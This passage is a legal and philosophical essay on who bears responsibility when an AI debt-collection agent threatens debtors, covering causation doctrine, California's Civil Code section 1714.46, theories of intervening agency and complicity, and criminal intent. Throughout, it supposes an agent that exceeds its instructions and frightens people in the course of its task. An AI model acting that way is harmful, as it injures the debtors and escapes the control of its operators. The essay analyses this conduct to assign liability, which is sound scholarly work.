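Much depends on how specifically the defendant must be able to foresee the later event. In the Canadian case *R v Maybin* (2012), which the Court of Appeal discusses in *Wallace*, two brothers punched a man unconscious in a bar, and the bar's bouncer then hit him in the head. He died, and doctors could not tell whose blow had killed him. The Supreme Court of Canada held that it was enough if the general nature of the later act and the risk of harm were foreseeable when the brothers threw their punches. They did not need to have foreseen the bouncer's particular attack. By that standard, Matthias's point that nobody can predict exactly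 what a learning machine will do gives an operator little defence.

### Whether an AI's choice can qualify

An AI agent might well meet the requirement that the act be informed, because it may have all the relevant facts, unlike the boy with the laudanum. It may also act deliberately, at least in the sense of comparing several ways to get the money before choosing threats.

It is harder to say whether the agent's choice is free. Its training and instructions determine its behaviour, but that doesn't settle the matter, because courts have never required a human choice to be uncaused. They look for particular pressures and incapacities, such as duress or extreme youth. One could argue that the agent is unfree because it contacts debtors only for the firm's purposes, whereas Bosque injected the heroin for his own reasons. But a human collector also works towards an employer's goal, and if he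 decided to threaten people, the law would treat that as a free choice.

A better answer is that the reasons for the rule do not apply to an AI system that has no legal capacity. Hart and Honoré were writing about a second *person*. In *Kennedy*, the Lords treated informed adults as autonomous, and blaming the supplier for Bosque's decision would have denied him that autonomy. The rule also usually leaves somebody to hold responsible, because the thief who climbs the ladder can go to prison even if the ladder's owner is not liable. The ability to plan carefully and understand a good deal is not enough to break the chain, since a clever child may have it and the law still does not let the child's choice relieve the adult who arranged it of responsibility.

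This could change if the law gave AI agents legal duties, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. They want the humans to remain liable, but a defence lawyer might argue that an agent able to breach a legal duty can also break the chain of causation. A legislature could block that argument by providing that an agent's breach does not relieve its operator of liability.

Mike Masnick (2026), in Techdirt's *Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law*, reports a ruling by the US federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit that when an AI agent does the work, a person "accesses" the computer. The ruling interprets one word in a hacking statute and doesn't decide when a chain of causation breaks, but it doesn't support an operator that wants to treat its agent as a separate actor. Masnick points out that it is then difficult to determine which person accessed the computer.

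### The operator's dilemma

To use this defence, the firm has to persuade a court that its agent is very like a person. It would produce evidence that the agent understood the rules, considered the alternatives and decided for itself. The debtor's lawyer could use the same evidence to ask why the firm chose such an agent and gave it a list of debtors, a vague goal and no supervisor. A simple agent would have made no independent choice that could break the chain, while the firm had more reason to watch an agent sophisticated enough to choose.

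The comparison with a person also works against the firm in civil cases. A debt-collection agent most resembles an employee, and an employee's free choice to do wrong at work does not generally relieve the employer of civil liability. The stronger that resemblance, the less the comparison helps the firm. Bosque, by contrast, was not working for Kennedy, and the thief was not working for the owner of the ladder.

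Criminal law gives the firm more room to escape responsibility. A human whose free choice breaks the chain is normally guilty himself, and anyone who encouraged him can be convicted as an accessory. Prosecutors do not have to prove that an accessory caused the crime, so Kennedy's defence would not help a gang leader who sends adults out to rob people. But if a court held that an AI agent's choice was free, deliberate and informed, and that the agent could not be guilty of anything, the firm would not have caused the threat or encouraged a guilty principal. Deploying the AI system would then launder the firm's criminal responsibility, unless another offence covered what the firm had done.

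Courts can avoid this result by refusing to treat the agent's choice as free, deliberate and informed. They would have good reason to refuse, because the law would otherwise relieve the operator of liability even though the agent cannot be held liable instead.

### The four cases

English law combines the two approaches. The textbook *Smith and Hogan's Criminal Law*, which the Court of Appeal quotes in *Wallace*, states that, as a general rule, a third party's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causation whether or not it was foreseeable, while any other act by a third party breaks it only if it was not reasonably foreseeable.

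In case A of the debt-collection example, the firm ordered the threats and the agent carried out the order. Hart and Honoré's rule would not apply even if the agent were a person, because that person would have been acting together with the firm. The firm also cannot claim that the threats were unforeseeable.

In case B, where the firm expected threats but did not order them, the choice of approach could decide the outcome. If the agent's decision counted as free, deliberate and informed, it would break the chain of causation even though the firm expected it. Kennedy surely expected Bosque to use the syringe, and Bosque's decision still broke the chain. On the foreseeability approach, the firm's expectation would be among the best evidence a debtor could have against it. A firm that wanted to launder responsibility through the law of causation would therefore plan for case B and hope that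 courts treated its agent's decision like an adult's. As long as they do not, the textbook's rule depends on whether the threats were foreseeable, and the firm loses because it expected them.

The firm in case C ignored an obvious risk that the agent would make threats, so the threats were reasonably foreseeable and did not break the chain of causation. The Restatement gives the same answer, because the chance that an agent will abuse debtors is a large part of what makes it careless to leave one unsupervised. However, the firm would not be liable for every harm its carelessness caused. If a debtor broke her ankle hurrying to answer a polite call from the agent, her fall would be unrelated to the risk the firm should have guarded against.

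In case D, the chain breaks under the textbook's rule because nobody could have foreseen the threats. The agent's choice is not what breaks it, since a freak electrical fault that scrambled the firm's messages would have broken it too. Under the Restatement, a court would hardly need to consider causation, because a firm that took proper care has usually done nothing wrongful. But if lawmakers created a strict liability offence of causing threats to debtors, and courts applied *Empress Car*, the firm might be convicted even then. The prosecution would argue that AI agents that go beyond their instructions are now as familiar as vandals who open taps.

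That argument shows how much foreseeability depends on how the event is described. It is always foreseeable that an agent will do something its operator did not ask for, but never that it will send a specific sentence to a specific debtor. *Maybin* points to a level of detail between these, such as abusive messages to debtors.

Juries may hold companies liable where the doctrine would not. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. Some of those verdicts would be right, because companies do call conduct unexpected when they never looked for it, but others would come from hindsight. In *Maybin*, the Canadian court judged foreseeability at the time of the defendant's own act, which for the firm means when it deployed the agent or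 decided to keep using it.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has legislated on this question. The Assembly passed Assembly Bill 316 by 70 votes to 1, the governor signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have succeeded with the defence that the bill would abolish, and cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an example of an attempt. The bill's supporters did not want to wait for more attempts. One sponsor complained that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product-liability rules as a corner shop.

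Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected this definition to cover everything from search engines and social media algorithms to the most advanced models. The debt-collection agent plainly falls within it.

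Subdivision (b) applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that the plaintiff alleges harmed her. It is not a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", and the defendant may not assert that it did. The argument would therefore fail if a judge considered it, and the defendant is not supposed to put it to a jury either.

The three verbs cover both the firm and its supplier. The law firm Baker Botts reads them as covering the whole supply chain, including a business that rents an AI tool and knows little about how the underlying model works. But they may not cover everyone who benefits. A landlord who passes an unpaid bill to the collection firm, without knowing that it uses an AI agent, has arguably not developed, modified or used the AI.

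The section does not define "autonomously", and the ban would matter much more if the word covered every harm that the defendant did not foresee. That reading was possible early in the legislative process. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee wrote that defendants might argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, and that the bill was meant to bar this argument. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted that analysis. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability and risk making companies liable without fault. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that defendants would be unable to present any evidence about an AI system.

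The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), records that the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence. The resulting subdivision (c) gives the industry groups most of what they had asked for. Under paragraph (1), a defendant may still present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability".

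The drafting is awkward because an affirmative defence is a reason for escaping liability that the defendant has to prove, whereas the plaintiff normally has to prove causation. However, California's standard jury instructions treat a third party's extraordinary conduct as an affirmative defence, called a superseding cause. A firm might try to present its agent as the third party. Subdivision (b) seems to forbid that argument, but the firm could use the same evidence to show that nobody could have foreseen the threats.

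The two subdivisions make sense together if (b) excludes arguments about what the agent is and (c) allows arguments about what the firm could have known. The firm may not deny liability because the agent made its own decision, but it may argue that no careful company would have expected such a decision. On this reading, California has in effect ruled out Hart and Honoré's defence for AI systems in civil cases and kept foreseeability. The law is also weaker than the Assembly's committees described, because firms can still make the argument that the committees expected it to block.

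Paragraph (2) of subdivision (c) lets a defendant present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", meaning their share of the blame. The firm could blame its supplier, and the supplier could blame the firm. In many California injury cases, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for things like pain and distress. A debtor whose main injury is fear could therefore go uncompensated for the supplier's share if the supplier has no money or is beyond the court's reach. The section prevents a firm from shifting blame onto the machine but lets it spread blame among the many companies that helped build it. A defendant might even argue that the AI itself is the other "entity", though a court that accepted this would be allowing the defence that the section forbids.

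None of this makes operators liable without fault. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that plaintiffs still have to establish every element of their claims. In a civil suit over the threats, the section would make little difference to the firm in case A, which ordered them and could hardly blame the agent. It would stop a firm in case B or C from relying solely on the defense that the agent came up with the threats itself, though those firms should lose on foreseeability even without the section. The firm in case D should still defeat a negligence claim, provided it can prove that it tested and supervised the agent carefully. Baker Botts advises companies to keep test results and monitoring logs as evidence of such care, but the same logs would also help a debtor if the threats had been predictable from the start.

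So the main effect may be on cases that never reach a verdict. A debtor with a modest claim is more likely to give up or settle for little if the firm can threaten her with years of argument about whether software makes its own decisions. Ruling out that argument in advance is useful even if it would have failed in court. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that the legislature was barring a defense before it had settled when plaintiffs could sue.

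No reported court decision appears to have applied section 1714.46 yet. A judge may have the chance to apply it in California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026.

The section also applies only to civil actions. The press release from Maggy Krell's office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, describes it as a rule for "civil defendants", and the section's text refers throughout to harm to a plaintiff. Courts have often applied Hart and Honoré's rule in criminal trials, including *Kennedy*, and section 1714.46 would not prevent a firm prosecuted over the threats from arguing that its agent had acted on its own. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on 30 September 2026 US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that are misused.

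## Whether harm done through another agent is less one's own

A court can decide that the debt-collection firm caused a threat without deciding how far the wrong was the firm's own. Many people would think worse of a manager who threatened a debtor by phone than of one whose AI agent did so unasked. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) compares the intermediary, on this common view, to a resistor, which weakens whatever passes through it. The article quotes Sanford Kadish, who called it "an ingrained view of the world" that blame depends on the causal route to a harm, but found the origin of this view "a bit mysterious".

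### What other people freely do

Alan Gewirth defended this feeling with a principle. In 1981 he imagined that terrorists will destroy a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth thought that Abrams must refuse and would not then be responsible for the deaths in the city. He based this on the principle of the intervening action, which Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) quotes in full, rather than on the idea that Abrams would merely let people die or would not intend their deaths. Under this principle, if something A does or fails to do leads to harm to C, A is not morally responsible for the harm when B acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth argued that B's act is then the more direct cause of the harm and, unlike A's conduct, is sufficient for it.

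Bernard Williams had reached a related conclusion in 1973 using the story of Jim, a traveller who arrives in a South American town where a captain named Pedro is about to have twenty villagers shot. Pedro offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. Otherwise, all twenty will die. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, but he objected to the utilitarian view that the answer is obvious. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. If Jim declines, Williams thought, it is misleading to say that he killed twenty people by means of Pedro, because that leaves out Pedro's own intentions and projects.

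Gardner (2007) does not accept even this much. In *Complicity and Causality*, he reworks the story with kidnappers who tell their victim that if he refuses to commit one murder, he will be at fault for the many they commit. Gardner thinks they are right, though they leave out that they will be at fault too.

Whatever the answer for Jim, both arguments are most persuasive when the first person wants no part in the harm. Gewirth also used his principle to defend Martin Luther King Jr. against the charge that he was responsible for the riots and deaths that followed his marches. Abrams, Jim and King all face somebody else's violent plans. The debt-collection firm made its own plan to get money from debtors, so its position is closer to Pedro's than to Jim's.

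Gewirth's principle, read literally, would nevertheless protect the firm. It would also protect anyone who hires a killer, since the killer knows what he is doing and intends the death. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, concludes that the principle gives the wrong result if Abrams does torture his mother. Abrams's own act would then come between the terrorists' threat and his mother's death, so the terrorists would escape responsibility for a killing they had demanded. Green also considers a much less important demand. If Abrams let a city burn rather than hand over his watch, it would be strange to say that he bore no responsibility at all. Someone might restrict the principle to cases in which the first person would otherwise have to violate a right, but teaching notes from Pomona College point out that this restriction needs its own justification.

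Both arguments also depend on what the intermediary is like. Gewirth's principle requires that the intermediary, B, know the circumstances and be at least reckless, so it never applies to an AI agent if such an agent cannot have those states of mind. For Williams's argument to apply, Pedro needs less knowledge but more independence, because Williams objects to treating a man with projects of his own as a mechanism through which Jim affects the world. In case B of the debt-collection example, the threats serve the firm's project and not the agent's, so Williams's argument does not help the firm. His argument has more force in case D, where the agent came up with something nobody had planned, but that firm has a better defence because it took proper care.

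### Blame that nobody has to divide

Michael Zimmerman replied to the intervening-action view in "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985), arguing that another person's free act need not reduce the responsibility of whoever acted first. People may think otherwise because they picture blame as a pie, so that a larger share for one person leaves less for everyone else. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, cites Zimmerman as one of several critics of this "pie model" and uses a pair of cases to defend a similar conclusion.

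In the first case, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots at him, knowing he has an 80% chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved and that Omar believes the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist the desire for revenge but freely chooses to act on it. Mouzone dies in both cases.

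Blomberg finds no difference between the cases that reduces Stringer's blame. In both, Stringer controlled what he did, intended it to kill Mouzone, and foresaw roughly how it would. He is therefore fully to blame for the killing in the second case, and so is Omar. Blomberg uses "fully" to mean that Stringer has no excuse and that his blame is in proportion to the evil he intended and foresaw. Stringer would escape criminal liability in every legal system Blomberg knows of. Blomberg thinks that this may be sensible policy, because courts have trouble finding out what people like Stringer foresaw, but that it does not make Stringer any less guilty morally.

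One objection is that Stringer had too little control over the outcome. Omar might have noticed a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that the person responsible for a result is the one whose behaviour most robustly causes it, meaning that it would still have done so in somewhat different circumstances. By that test, Omar is responsible and Stringer is not. Blomberg answers that someone who kills with an absurdly complicated contraption is still a murderer, even if the slightest disturbance would have stopped it working. In his view, responsibility depends on foresight, and robustness matters mainly because it makes results easier to foresee. He adds that Stringer might be ready to shoot Mouzone himself if Omar failed, in which case the death never depended much on Omar. A firm that kept replacing its agents until one brought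 in enough money would be in the same position. Even if a particular agent had behaved well, the firm would have gone on to the next.

Blomberg also assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck, which some philosophers deny. They would blame Stringer only for what he tried to do. But they would have to say the same about the shooting, so their view does not favour the man who acts through somebody else.

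Stringer picked Omar because Omar was already vengeful, and knowing this allowed him to foresee the killing. Choosing the intermediary therefore strengthens Zimmerman's reply and weakens Williams's argument. Suppose the debt-collection firm tries out three agents, finds that one collects far more than the others by frightening people, and keeps that one. The firm is in much the same position as Stringer, even though it has not trained the agent or told it to threaten anybody. If the firm looked only at the totals and never asked why one agent did so well, it would be in case C. Blomberg thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently leads another person to do wrong can also be responsible for that wrong, though less than fully to blame.

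The first person does not have to answer for everything the second does. If Omar killed Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, Blomberg would not blame Stringer for the brutality. Likewise, if a firm expected its agent to make vague threats, and the agent instead described what would happen to a debtor's children, the firm might not be to blame for the additional cruelty.

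A free intermediary may add a wrong without reducing anyone else's blame. In one of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it and damages property. The vandal wrongs the property's owners. He also wrongs the worker, by using the worker's mistake for a purpose the worker rejects and so making him liable for the damage. In a second version, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake and a gale pushes the bulldozer backwards. The damage may be the same, but nobody has wronged the worker. If an AI agent cannot wrong anyone, then the firm in case C, like the worker in the second version, can regret what happened but cannot complain that its agent betrayed it.

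Bazargan-Forward also offers a less mysterious explanation for judging the first person more leniently, that the first act usually carries less risk. If leaving the keys in the bulldozer creates a 10% chance that someone will take it, and anyone who takes it has a 50% chance of doing damage, the worker creates a 5% risk of damage and the vandal a 50% risk. The difference comes from these probabilities and not from the vandal's freedom. With AI agents, the first act can carry more risk than the second, because an agent that makes a threat in one conversation in a thousand will make about ten threats in ten thousand conversations.

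### Intermediaries made to order

Developers train AI agents to have certain tendencies, and operators adjust those tendencies with instructions. Philosophers have written a great deal about agents whom somebody else has designed or controlled, but mostly to work out whether anyone could be responsible if determinism were true. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature settle every choice.

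Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason that way. In the third, strict training by his family and community had the same effect. In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In every case, Plum acts on his own desires and meets the conditions for responsibility usually set by philosophers who think it is compatible with determinism. Pereboom argues that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case and that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, so he is not responsible in the fourth either. Some critics reply that direct control of Plum's brain prevents him from acting intentionally, which would make the argument fail at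 the first case.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument has a similar structure. In its central case, which Blomberg quotes, a supremely intelligent being called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will deliberate rationally and then choose to bring that event about. If Ernie is not responsible for his choice and does not differ in any relevant way from other people in a deterministic universe, then they are not responsible for their choices either.

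These arguments are about whether Plum and Ernie are responsible, not whether the neuroscientists or Diana are, and they contain no rule for moving blame from one party to the other. But suppose Diana wanted Ernie to kill someone. If Ernie is not responsible for the killing, Diana has used him much as the mother in *Michael* used the nurse's son. If he is responsible, Zimmerman's reply applies and she may be fully to blame as well. She has no excuse in either case. Blomberg considers her fully blameworthy and reports that Mele also holds her responsible.

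Pereboom's conclusion would not help an operator escape blame by using an AI agent. If determinism rules out deserved blame for everyone, that includes neuroscientists and debt collectors whose choices are determined. A firm that threatened people by telephone would therefore be excused just as much as one that used an AI agent.

Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do, whereas real developers can only make some kinds of behaviour more likely. If neuroscientists made Plum selfish in order to have Ms White killed, they are guilty of arranging a murder. If they made him selfish for an unrelated experiment and had never heard of her, they may have been reckless with Plum and everyone near him.

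One party can also shape an agent and another aim it. A supplier might train an agent to be relentless without having debtors in mind, and a collection firm might then send it after debtors because it is relentless. Neither company has done everything that Diana did. On Zimmerman's view, each is to blame according to what it intended and could foresee, however much blame the other deserves. If blame were instead a fixed amount to be divided, each could assign most of it to the other, and both would seem less blameworthy than a single firm that did the whole job.

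### Principals and accomplices

Philosophers who write about complicity extend the law's distinction between principals and accessories, whom they call accomplices, to moral wrongs in general. Gardner bases the distinction on causation. In his account, to kill is to cause a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. A man who pays a hitman causes the victim's death, but the hitman is the killer, "and there can be only one". Gardner calls killing and torture "nonproxyable", adapting a term of Kadish's, because nobody can do them through another killer or torturer. He does not think the hitman's free will weakens the causal link between the payment and the death. The hitman might change his mind after taking the money, but Gardner treats that as causally no different from the wind changing after somebody throws a ball.

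Gardner's distinction implies that killing with a machine that is not a responsible agent would be more fully the client's own wrong than hiring a person to kill. The client who hires a hitman is only an accomplice because the hitman is a responsible agent who has to justify what he does. If the client instead sends an armed drone that chooses its own route and moment of attack, and the drone is not a responsible agent, the client is the only killer. The client would be an accomplice only if the drone counted as someone who could owe the victim's family a justification.

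Being an accomplice rather than the main offender might not reduce a person's responsibility much. Under an 1861 English statute, courts can try and punish someone who helps or procures a serious crime "as a principal offender". In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) questions whether the law should have a separate category of accomplices.

Gardner also holds that accomplices must make a causal contribution, and he defends this view against the legal philosopher Michael Moore in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*. He requires that the encouragement or assistance have some actual effect, but not that the crime would have failed without it. If a burglar uses borrowed tools he didn't need to get in, the lender has still contributed to this burglary, even though a different one would have happened without the tools.

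Christopher Kutz thinks this stretches the idea of a cause too far. Someone who gives a murderer a red shirt instead of a green one also replaces one version of the crime with another, but does not help to kill anybody. In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in, even if they make no difference to it. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved about 8,000 airmen, none of whom individually affected how much of the city burned. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* argues that a theory can deal with harms that would have happened anyway and still require everyone responsible to be causally involved.

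It can be hard to prove that someone's contribution to a harm made a difference, as an Alabama case from the 1890s shows. A judge, Tally, knew that his brothers-in-law had gone to kill a man named Ross. When somebody sent Ross a warning by telegram, Tally wired the telegraph operator not to deliver it. Nobody could prove that the warning would have saved Ross, but the court held it was enough that Tally had deprived him of "a single chance of life". An employee of the debt-collection firm who switched off a filter for threatening messages could be in the same position if nobody knew whether the filter would have caught the message that a particular debtor received.

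The dispute matters less for the firm, which is plainly a cause of the threats, than for suppliers, who can often say that a competitor would have sold the firm a similar agent. Gardner discusses this as the arms dealer's defence. He replies that the dealer can use other people's sales to justify his own only if he sold arms to prevent theirs, which arms dealers plainly do not do. A supplier could meet this condition if it took the contract because its agent had safeguards that the competitor's lacked.

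Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin classify helpers more finely. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains that everyone in a gang that robs a bank is a co-principal, including the lookout and the getaway driver, because they commit the robbery together. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are also co-principals. By the same reasoning, a supplier that tuned an agent to frighten debtors because the firm asked it to would be a co-principal with the firm, not just a contributor to the wrong.

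People who only contribute to a wrong can be more or less to blame. According to *What is complicity?*, a person is complicit only if they contribute to the act, know that they are contributing, and know that the act is wrong. Someone who meets these conditions but did not act voluntarily is complicit but not blameworthy. Otherwise, blame increases with how essential and how voluntary the contribution was, and with how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Read strictly, the knowledge conditions would clear a supplier that deliberately avoided learning what its customers did with its agents, so they need a further clause for people who should have known.

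### Measuring a causal share

If eleven people approve the use of an agent, it can seem that each of them has done less than one person would have done by deciding alone. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure this. They count an act as a cause if the result depends on it, either as things stand or after some change in other circumstances, subject to conditions that rule out spurious causes. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes needed before the act becomes decisive. The act's degree of responsibility for the result is then

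1/(*k* + 1).

An act that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. If five of them had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* would be 0 and each would have a degree of responsibility of 1. The five who voted against the candidate would have a degree of 0. In a 1,001–0 vote, each voter's degree is 1/501.

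Unlike in a vote, adding participants to a chain does not reduce each one's degree of responsibility. Suppose the firm deploys an agent, the agent sends a threat, and the threat frightens a debtor. She would not have been frightened if the firm had not deployed the agent, so *k* is 0 for the deployment and its degree of responsibility is 1. Nor would she have been frightened if the agent had not sent the message, so the message also has a degree of 1. If the firm added a subsidiary, a contractor and three more agents to pass the task along, every necessary link would still have a degree of 1.

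Redundancy lowers a cause's degree of responsibility. If the firm sets four agents on the same debtor and any one of their threats would have frightened her just as much, three of the messages would have to disappear before the fourth became decisive, so each message has a degree of 1/4. But the firm's single decision to deploy all four agents keeps a degree of 1, because cancelling it would have stopped every message. An operator therefore cannot reduce its own degree by using more agents, though its directors could reduce theirs by deciding by majority vote. If all eleven approve the deployment, each has a degree of 1/6, whereas a director who gave the order alone would have a degree of 1.

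A supplier who says that a competitor would have sold the same agent presents a harder problem. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Billy's throw is not a cause, so its degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's degree is 1 if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we refuse to consider his perfectly aimed rock missing, her degree is 1/2, because the bottle's breaking depends on her throw only if Billy does not throw. The supplier's degree could likewise be 1 or 1/2, depending on whether it is reasonable to imagine that the competitor was ready to sell but made no sale, which the formula does not determine.

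None of these figures is a share of blame. Shares have to add up to a whole, but the degrees in the 11–0 vote add up to 11/6, and those of the majority in the 6–5 vote add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the related point that the measure does not behave like a probability. Someone who did nothing wrong can also have a high figure. The debtor's missed payment, for example, has a degree of responsibility of 1 for her own fright. And a director is no less guilty because five colleagues whose votes weren't needed voted the same way.

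Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, separate from the degree of responsibility, that takes account of what a person believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility the person would have for the outcome across all the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

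This second measure separates some of the debt-collection cases that the first cannot. If the firm in case B thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent will threaten someone, its degree of blame for such a threat is 0.9. If the firm in case C has never considered that possibility, its degree of blame is 0 by its own beliefs. But Chockler and Halpern point out that a lawyer may argue from what a defendant should have believed. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without checking for high blood pressure, which is well documented to make the drug deadly. If the firm in case C should have seen a 50% chance of threats, its degree of blame by that standard is 0.5. The firm in case D has a degree of blame close to 0 by either standard.

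The measure gives the firms in case A and case B the same degree of blame if they are equally confident. A firm that orders threats and is 90% confident that its agent will obey also has a degree of blame of 0.9. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions, and they accept that moral judgments need them.

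## Whether the law can join a person's intention to a machine's act

Criminal courts usually have to consider intentions, which Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame leaves out. Most serious crimes require the same person to commit the forbidden act and have a particular state of mind while doing it. A human collector who threatens a debtor by phone meets both requirements. When an AI agent sends the threat, the agent performs the act, but the only minds the law recognises are those of people at the firm, who may not know about the threat.

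This makes a criminal case against an operator most likely to fail on intention. A court could find that the firm caused the threat and that the agent was its instrument, and still have to acquit because nobody at the firm meant to threaten anyone.

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' intent to it. Under American federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. But this liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out, and an AI agent has no intent in the conventional legal sense. Suppose a firm's debt collector threatens people, and the firm replaces him with an AI agent that makes the same threats. A court can no longer rely on the collector's intent to convict the firm, so the replacement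 removes the firm's criminal liability unless somebody else there had the required state of mind.

### Intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The Model Penal Code ranks four states of mind. A person acts purposely if the result is his conscious aim, and knowingly if he is practically certain that his conduct will bring it about. He acts recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't.

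The firm in case A of the debt-collection example acts purposely, and the federal rule about wilfully causing an act joins its purpose to the agent's message. The firm in case B wants the money and expects the agent to get it by threats. Its lawyer could argue that it never aimed at threats, since it would have been just as pleased if debtors had paid after a polite reminder. A robber would also be pleased to get the wallet without showing his gun, but he chose the gun as his means, whereas the firm left the choice of means to the agent. Whether the firm acted purposely depends on whether leaving the choice to an agent it expects to choose threats amounts to choosing them.

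Knowledge is easier to prove than intention and is sometimes enough for a conviction. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a man posted violent lyrics about his estranged wife on Facebook. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction for sending threats because the trial judge had instructed the jury to consider only how a reasonable person would have expected others to take the posts. It held that purpose or knowledge would satisfy the statute, but did not decide whether recklessness would. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), it held that the First Amendment allows states to punish people who make threats recklessly. A legislature could therefore write an offence that covers more than cases A and B.

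How certain the firm is that its agent will make threats depends partly on whether one considers a single debtor or all of them. Even an agent that seldom makes threats will make some if it contacts enough debtors, so the firm can be practically certain that somebody will receive a threat, although it would be surprised to learn that any particular debtor had. Similarly, a company that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that some workers will die, yet prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing them. One reason is that the buildings are worth some risk and the company tries to reduce it. The firm in case B has no such excuse, because the threats serve no legitimate purpose and the firm does nothing to prevent them.

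Criminal law may treat firms within case C very differently. A manager who reads the supplier's warning that the agent sometimes becomes abusive, and still deploys it without a filter, is reckless. A manager who never opens the warning is at most negligent, and apart from some kinds of homicide, few serious crimes can be committed through negligence. Civil courts would find both managers careless. The firm in case D took proper care, so it has none of the four states of mind.

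The knowledge the law requires may also be spread across a firm. An engineer might have seen the agent threaten someone during testing, while the executive who approved its use saw only the sales figures. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and a federal appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Courts have been much less willing to combine employees' states of mind into an intention that none of them had. Adding up what the engineer and the executive knew might show that the firm knew about the threats, but it would not show that the firm intended them.

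### Wilful blindness

A rule that makes people liable only if they knew a fact gives them a reason not to learn it. Courts respond with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats someone as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The leading American statement of the doctrine is in the patent case Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB.

The French company SEB had patented a fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, wanted to make fryers for the American company Sunbeam. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the model carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him the design was copied. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court had to decide whether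 Pentalpha knew it was encouraging others to infringe a patent. By eight votes to one, the Court held that wilful blindness was enough, and set out a two-part test.

1. The defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The lower court asked only whether Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court considered that test too close to recklessness and applied a stricter one, which it thought the evidence against Pentalpha still met. Justice Kennedy objected that wilful blindness isn't knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. Although this was a patent case, the Court took the doctrine of wilful blindness from criminal law, and federal courts have since applied its test in prosecutions.

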